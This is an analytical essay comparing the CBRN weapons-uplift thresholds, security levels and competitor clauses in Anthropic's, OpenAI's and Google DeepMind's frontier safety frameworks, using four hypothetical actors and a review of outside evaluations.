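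The argument is sound if whoever steals the model also uses it. But a capable criminal group might steal the weights to sell them, and an angry employee might publish them, even if neither has any interest in weapons. The argument also depends on the company's decision to consider only actors with low to medium resources. If the threshold covered rich state programs, their ability to steal the model would be a reason for stronger security.

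Google DeepMind's 2026 change addresses part of this problem. Earlier versions recommended SL2, as frontierrisk reports, while SL2+ adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, such as dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks and constant threat hunting. The company thus strengthened its protection against insiders less than a year after Anthropic narrowed its own, although both companies were mainly concerned about giving weapons help to people who could not easily steal a model.

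SL2+ may also give some protection against states. Google DeepMind suggests security exercises that simulate "Advanced Persistent Threat" groups, a term that usually refers to state-backed hackers, and says its actual security may often exceed its recommendations. But it describes the standard as protection against insiders and non-state actors, and it can approve a model secured below the recommended level if it judges that security adequate.

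### The cost of naming a state

If a threshold concerns novices and the model would be of little use to a state, a company can reasonably use security that stops criminals but not intelligence services. That security is inadequate for a threshold about state programs, because it leaves the model exposed to theft by states. To be consistent, a company that names states as recipients of uplift should therefore aim for something like SL4 or higher.

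Google DeepMind warns that SL4, which it recommends only for models that can fully automate AI research, may have "substantial innovation costs". Anthropic plans "moonshot" projects for its own threshold on automated research, to explore security against the world's best-resourced attackers. This suggests that Anthropic doesn't think anyone has solved the problem.

In August, OpenAI said that stricter security in its research environments had caused "great cost and delays". It had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and its new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference being monitored. But OpenAI introduced these measures mainly to contain its own models after the Hugging Face incident, so the figures don't show how great the burden of keeping out a state would be.

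None of the companies says that cost influenced which actors it named in a weapons threshold, though a company can avoid an expensive requirement by defining its threshold around amateurs. Google DeepMind weighs harm to innovation when it recommends security for models that help with cyberattacks, but doesn't mention it in the corresponding explanation for weapons.

The cyber example also counts against the suspicion, because a company can evidently name states without committing to the security needed to stop them. Google DeepMind acknowledges in that example that well-resourced states might want the model, but still recommends SL2+ because it thinks automated defenses and social adaptation make higher levels unnecessary.

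Anthropic's history is also mixed evidence on whether it chose its wording to save money. It named state programs in March 2025, when its policy still tied thresholds to required safeguards, which is hard to explain if it wanted to save money. But it postponed the expense by leaving ASL-4 unwritten. Removing the reference to states in February 2026 saved it little, because the same rewrite freed it from having to meet the security it recommended.

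I would expect cost to have more influence on rule-outs than on wording, but that is also only an inference.

### Adjusting safeguards to competitors

In 2025, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and seriously endangered the world by doing so. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered the safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

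OpenAI's clause is stricter. Besides confirming the situation and acknowledging the change, OpenAI must judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. Anthropic's 2025 clause had no such minimum.

Google DeepMind has the most freedom of the three companies. It can consider its security adequate if its measures match those others apply to similar models, and it can adjust its recommended levels if comparable public models have weaker security. It can also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Its framework does not require it to announce these judgments publicly when it makes them.

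Anthropic does not promise to follow its recommendations for the industry unilaterally, so it no longer needs a clause allowing it to lower its safeguards to its competitors' level. If it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to an already high overall risk, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision. It must also explain how its safeguards compare with those of its competitors.

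The current policy also commits Anthropic to delay development if necessary when it has a clear lead, or when all its leading competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. But both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that reached only the threshold for novel weapons would trigger neither. Anthropic would still make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost, though not necessarily by delaying a release.

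Competitors' security matters especially for theft by states, because a state can steal from whichever developer is easiest to rob. If two companies have equally useful models and one is at SL4 while the other is at SL2, the first company's extra security may do little to slow a weapons program. Google DeepMind similarly says its recommendations will be of limited use unless the whole field applies them. But every company can use this argument to justify waiting for the others. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a careless rival helps somewhat, but a company can easily keep that promise and still be unable to stop a state.

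## Four kinds of weapons help classified under each framework

All three companies have a level for a novice who makes a known agent and, with some conditions, for an expert who makes a new one. They differ most over skilled people who work on known agents. Four hypothetical cases show where they part:

- The graduate: a person with an undergraduate science degree succeeds with a known agent.
- The funded team: a group of recent PhDs with a few million dollars reaches the level of a state program on known agents.
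- The expert: one trained scientist creates a new agent with pandemic potential.
- The state program: an established government program makes a known agent markedly faster.

In every case the agent is biological, and the result depends on help from an AI model.

The table takes CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). It compares them with version 3.4 of that policy, OpenAI's 2023 beta framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). The table classifies kinds of help rather than whole models. A model that could raise the funded team to the level of a state program could almost certainly help the graduate too, so it would probably need safeguards already.

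| Framework | Graduate | Funded team | Expert | State program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | No | Definition only | Probably not | Headline only |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Known-weapons row | Probably no row | Novel-weapons row, unless the expert is already world-leading | No weapons row |
| OpenAI, beta | High | Medium | Critical | Medium |
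| OpenAI, version 2 | High | No level | Critical | No level |
| Google DeepMind, 1.0 | Amateur level | No level | Expert level | No level |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 | CCL or TCL, depending on the harm | Probably, if a few million dollars is "medium" | Probably, if the expert has modest resources | Only if the program has modest resources |

Most of these levels pair low skill with known agents, or high skill with new ones, so a skilled actor with a known agent fits neither pairing. Google DeepMind's current levels avoid this gap because they don't depend on the actor's skill or on whether the agent is new, but they exclude well-funded actors.

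### The graduate

The graduate's case is the easiest to classify. The remaining doubts are about how much harm the weapon could do and who counts as a novice.

Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold had no minimum level of harm. Version 3.4 of its framework limits the row for known weapons to those "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Helping a graduate make a weapon that could kill ten people would have met CBRN-3 but would not meet the current row. Anthropic therefore narrowed its threshold for novices in 2026 as well as its threshold for experts. Google DeepMind might place the same help at its lower level or at neither level, because it does not define "significant" or "severe" harm. OpenAI's High level has no minimum of its own, though the framework as a whole concerns harm to thousands of people.

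The companies also imagine slightly different novices. In the appendix to its 2025 policy, Anthropic assumes that attackers start with "no initial specialized expertise", which fits a physics graduate better than a biology graduate. OpenAI's definition fits the biology graduate better because it requires a basic *relevant* technical background. In the beta version of its framework, OpenAI had set the standard lower, at an introductory undergraduate course. A model that can guide the physics graduate can presumably guide the biology graduate too, but a model that can guide the biology graduate may not be able to guide the physics graduate. A company that tested only biology graduates might therefore report that a model had crossed OpenAI's threshold when it was still below Anthropic's.

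Google DeepMind's current wording does not mention education. A graduate with a large inheritance would still count as a novice under Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, but might have too much money to fit Google DeepMind's levels.

One success also proves little about a model, since that graduate may have been unusually talented. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes High for not specifying how many novices a model must enable, and the same criticism applies equally to CBRN-3.

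### The funded team

The definition in the appendix to Anthropic's 2025 policy describes junior biologists who approach the level of a world-class state team. It fits the funded team almost perfectly, but it does not cover a team that only catches up with a mediocre state program. The headline of CBRN-4 covers the funded team only if it works for a state.

In version 3.4, Anthropic still has a team like this in mind for its higher weapons row. But that row is about novel weapons, so the team seems to count only when it makes one.

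The row could also be read as covering a funded team that needed a world-leading specialist to make a known agent. Anthropic writes about the barrier to "novel development of chemical and biological weapons", which could mean development by people who have never done it before, not development of a new agent. It also includes agent design only "as relevant", which might allow for cases where nobody has to design anything. This reading is unlikely, though, because the row is titled "Novel chemical/biological weapons production" and there is a separate row for "non-novel" weapons.

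The known-weapons row doesn't cover the team either, because it refers to people with basic technical backgrounds. However, Anthropic's recommendation in that row is broader than the threshold. Under it, a developer should show that neither lone users nor "relatively small teams" would pose a much greater risk of catastrophe, and it sets no limit on how skilled they can be. So once a model can help the graduate, the recommended safety argument should also cover the funded team. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation, so the gap may matter less in practice than the threshold suggests. The recommendation doesn't cover a large government program, because that isn't a relatively small team.

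OpenAI's beta put help of this kind at Medium, and version 2 has no level for it. It falls outside the capability threshold for High, which covers help to novices. PhD biologists do have "a basic relevant technical background", but OpenAI uses that phrase to explain the word "novice", and a team of PhD biologists is not a team of novices. If the team is private, it does fit the risk that OpenAI associates with High, which is terrorism by non-state actors using known kinds of threat. It also seems to meet OpenAI's condition that an outcome be new for "that threat actor, or for that cost".

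OpenAI had already seen a milder form of this help in real models. According to METR, OpenAI found in 2024 that o1-preview and o1-mini had reached Medium because they could help experts with operational planning for known biological threats. It did not treat a model as High until July 2025. For most of a year, its models gave experts meaningful help with known agents while remaining below the threshold for novices. This is weak evidence that a threshold for novices can miss a model that is useful to experts, because help with planning is much less than raising a small team to the level of a state program.

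Google DeepMind has moved in the other direction. The team fit neither level in version 1.0, because it was too qualified for the amateur level and its agent was too familiar for the expert level. In version 3.1 neither fact matters, and the classification depends on whether a few million dollars makes an actor "medium resourced". Anthropic's terms don't settle this, because Anthropic calls a program with millions of dollars "well-resourced".

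Google DeepMind assumes these actors are unlikely to attempt a serious theft, which suggests it means poorer ones, since a team with a few million dollars could probably hire competent criminals. Still, "medium" must include some groups, and a privately funded group of a dozen scientists is a natural candidate.

### The expert with a new agent

Both OpenAI versions put this case at Critical. The only real question about the wording is how deadly the agent must be. A new virus that spread around the world but killed only a small share of the people it infected would probably still count, because the highly lethal CDC Class A agent is only an example and OpenAI's stated concern is millions of deaths.

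Anthropic's current threshold concerns a well-resourced team, but a model that lets one ordinary expert create such an agent would probably cross it, because a team with millions of dollars could surely use the model to do the same. Pandemic potential also fits Anthropic's standard of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A February 2026 revision excluded agents about as harmful as that virus by requiring damage far beyond COVID-19, and a May revision included them again.

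The result changes if the expert is already among the few hundred best in the world. Anthropic's threshold concerns replacing such specialists, and here the model has only helped one. OpenAI's threshold refers to "an expert" and sets no upper limit on skill. The same help could therefore put a model at Critical under OpenAI's framework but below Anthropic's threshold.

CBRN-4 was poorly suited to the case of one scientist who makes one new agent. Its headline required a state program, and its definition required a team whose general capabilities approached those of a world-class team. The scientist does not clearly meet either requirement. A model that could help the scientist would probably have reached CBRN-4 anyway, because a government could have used it for "novel weapons design".

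Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework described this case directly. Under version 3.1, whether the case is covered depends on the expert's budget. A scientist in a modest laboratory probably qualifies, but one backed by a large institute may not, even though the agent and the danger are the same.

### The state program

The CBRN-4 headline covered the state program if it was only "moderately resourced". One of Anthropic's examples was "substantially accelerating existing processes", so the program could qualify without a new agent. The appendix definition did not fit an established program, because it described a team of recent PhDs trying to catch up.

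In version 3.4, Anthropic mentions weapons development only in the row on automated research, which concerns "large, top-tier teams". The 2025 headline covered middling state programs but not the richest ones. The new row nearly reverses this, since it leaves out middling programs and might describe the richest. Even a top-tier weapons program would not trigger it, however, because Anthropic's criteria concern AI research.

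OpenAI's beta framework is less clear about this case than about the funded team. Medium required a model to increase experts' ability to create a known threat, and an established program already has that ability. But in explaining the level, OpenAI wrote that users might learn critical information "faster than they could with existing resources", so giving a program such information sooner was probably enough for Medium.

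OpenAI still includes speed in its version 2 definition of biological and chemical capability, which is the ability to "accelerate and expand access to" research, development and skill-building. But the High and Critical tiers depend on what someone becomes able to create, not on how much sooner they create it. The lowest tier of OpenAI's governance framework does include help for experts, but groups it with models that offer little more than a search engine.

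Google DeepMind's current levels could cover help to a poor country's weapons program. The company would then have to estimate how much harm is added by speeding up the program. A government that finishes two years early has the weapon for two more years, but this adds little expected harm if the government is very unlikely to use it. The levels do not cover help to an established program in a wealthy country, so the company would not need to make this estimate.

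The next table shows when each company had a level that fitted the two cases with known agents and skilled actors.

| Period | Funded team | State program |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to October 2024 | OpenAI's Medium; arguably Anthropic's original ASL-3 | OpenAI's Medium; arguably Anthropic's original ASL-3 |
| October 2024 to March 2025 | OpenAI's Medium | OpenAI's Medium |
| March 31 to April 15, 2025 | OpenAI's Medium; CBRN-4's definition | OpenAI's Medium; CBRN-4's headline |
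| April to September 2025 | CBRN-4's definition | CBRN-4's headline |
| September 2025 to February 2026 | CBRN-4's definition; perhaps Google DeepMind's CCL | CBRN-4's headline; perhaps Google DeepMind's CCL for a poor program |
| Since February 24, 2026 | Perhaps Google DeepMind's CCL | Perhaps Google DeepMind's CCL for a poor program |

OpenAI and Anthropic both removed coverage from their frameworks. The removal made more difference at Anthropic, at least on paper, because Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4, while a model at OpenAI's Medium level needed no extra safeguards.

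### How the baseline changes the result

Each company considers how much a model adds, but they use different baselines. OpenAI's is the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is everything except generative AI, with no year named. Anthropic has used 2023 throughout, but the baseline was that year's online resources in CBRN-3 and is that year's best AI models in the current novel-weapons row.

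Suppose that 100 graduates try to make a known agent, and 12 succeed with a new model. The figures here are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Comparison | Successes without the new model | Increase with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 (OpenAI) | 2 | 6 times |
| Today's resources without generative AI (Google DeepMind) | 4 | 3 times |
| Online resources of 2023, including that year's chatbots (one reading of CBRN-3) | 5 | 2.4 times |
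| Everything available today, including rival models (Amazon and Meta) | 10 | 1.2 times |

If everyone used the limit of 2.8 times that Anthropic applied to its planning trial for Claude Opus 4, the model would exceed it against OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's baselines but not against the other two, even though the model and the graduates would be the same in each comparison.

Anthropic did not specify whether "online resources" included chatbots. If it excluded them, perhaps only three graduates would have succeeded in 2023, and the increase would be fourfold. Anthropic gave the control group in its Opus 4 trial only basic internet resources, which suggests that it did exclude chatbots. Whether the baselines include AI may therefore matter more than the two-year difference between them.

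Using a ratio also exaggerates some of the differences. In extra successes, the model's gains over the tools of 2021 and over those of 2023 with chatbots are fairly close, at 10 and 7, but its gain over everything available today is only 2. A company that counted extra successes would care much more about whether its baseline changes over time than about which early year it chose.

In a footnote to CBRN-3, Anthropic admitted that the comparison "is hard to make in practice" and said it wanted to know how much risk current frontier models were creating. The known-weapons row in version 3.4 has no baseline, so Anthropic's assessors can choose one for the graduate. The policy still sets one for teams working on novel weapons.

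None of these baselines suits the state program, because its capabilities in 2021 depended mainly on its own staff, facilities and unpublished results, and very little on public websites. The useful baseline would be how long the same program would take without the model, but an outsider would have to estimate that time for a program whose existence the government may deny.

### What outside comparisons cover

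Outside bodies have mostly compared the thresholds for novices. In a brief dated May 12, 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described an emerging industry consensus on a "non-expert uplift" threshold for biology. It found "full consensus" only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled actors, which is the graduate's case. Later framework revisions have largely kept that consensus, with the partial exception of Google DeepMind's, which now classifies people by their resources.

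The Forum counts reductions in the expertise, resources or time that low-skilled actors need. It therefore treats speed as dangerous for novices, but hardly any current level covers faster work by a state program. Its example for experts is a trained biologist who uses a model to design experiments more efficiently. This may cross a critical threshold if it helps the biologist create a highly dangerous new pathogen "more effectively" than would otherwise be possible. This standard is looser than OpenAI's requirement that the model "enable" the expert, but it still requires a new agent.

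The Forum mentions state programs in the same passage but does not cite Anthropic there, even though Anthropic's CBRN-4 is the only threshold in the Forum's table that refers to them. This may be an oversight, but it suggests that help to states was not central to the discussion.

To judge whether a model helps novices, the Forum recommends testing whether the model can predict the results of unpublished experiments and carry out biological research on its own. Experts could make at least as much use of these abilities as novices could, so companies may already have some of the evidence they would need for a threshold about skilled teams.

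METR's comparison, last updated in December 2025, shows that other companies had wording for the missing cases. Microsoft rated as Medium some assistance to a PhD-level expert working on a known threat, much as OpenAI once did. Meta's scenario in which a skilled, well-resourced group produces a high-impact agent fits the funded team well, because the agent need not be new. Its scenario for a group with extensive resources covers faster work only on a novel agent, so the state program would not have met it.

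METR describes the danger as novices or experts creating biological threats they "otherwise would be unable to", or models doing so autonomously. This includes the graduate, the funded team and the expert, but not a state program that merely works faster. The comparison also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so anyone who relies on it will conclude that Anthropic still has a threshold for state programs.

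The most detailed outside work on novices is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a July 2026 study by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. They complain that existing evaluations differ in how they define non-experts, which baselines they use and how they decide what counts as uplift. They propose minimum and maximum qualifications for each field. For biology, a participant must have completed at least one relevant college course but not an undergraduate major or minor in the field.

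Anthropic's example of a novice is someone with an undergraduate science degree. Under this rule, that person would be too qualified to take part if the degree were in biology, but a physics graduate who had taken one microbiology course could take part. So even the threshold everyone agrees on covers different people in different tests.

The researchers tested a model before its release by having 527 non-experts write attack plans with or without it. Specialists, 67 in all, graded the plans. The control groups could use a traditional search engine, which is close to Google DeepMind's baseline. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the measure's range. It also had to appear both when people wrote a new plan with the model and when they used it to improve an old one.

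Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least cause for concern. After the developers added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the limits when retested. These were written plans for attacks much smaller than the catastrophes in most of the frameworks. Even so, it is awkward that the only clear result was in a field where Anthropic and OpenAI no longer have a threshold.

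Gupta and colleagues deliberately excluded people with more training. They argue that experts can already plan or carry out an attack, so including them would inflate the measured uplift. This is a weak argument in a controlled trial, because experts in the control group would have the same knowledge and the comparison would subtract it. Experts have also been tested before. Their survey of earlier work lists an OpenAI trial with 50 experts and 50 students, which found at most mild uplift that was not significant after correction.

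Their other reason is that the test in most frameworks is whether a model "newly enables" someone who was not already a threat. That is a fair description of the thresholds for novices and a good reason to leave out the state program, which could already make the agent. But it is a reason to include the funded team, which could not have reached that level without the model. The researchers also place Google DeepMind's phrase about resources alongside the other companies' definitions of novices in a table that matches their criteria to the frameworks. Treating the two as equivalent leaves out the funded team, which has modest resources but a lot of skill.

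They gave each participant a character, a goal and an imaginary budget, which was $7,500 in three of the four fields. Another study could adapt this method to such a team by recruiting people with new PhDs, raising the budget to a few million dollars and keeping the rest of the design. Adapting it to the state program would be much harder, because new instructions can't give volunteers decades of secret results and a working production site.
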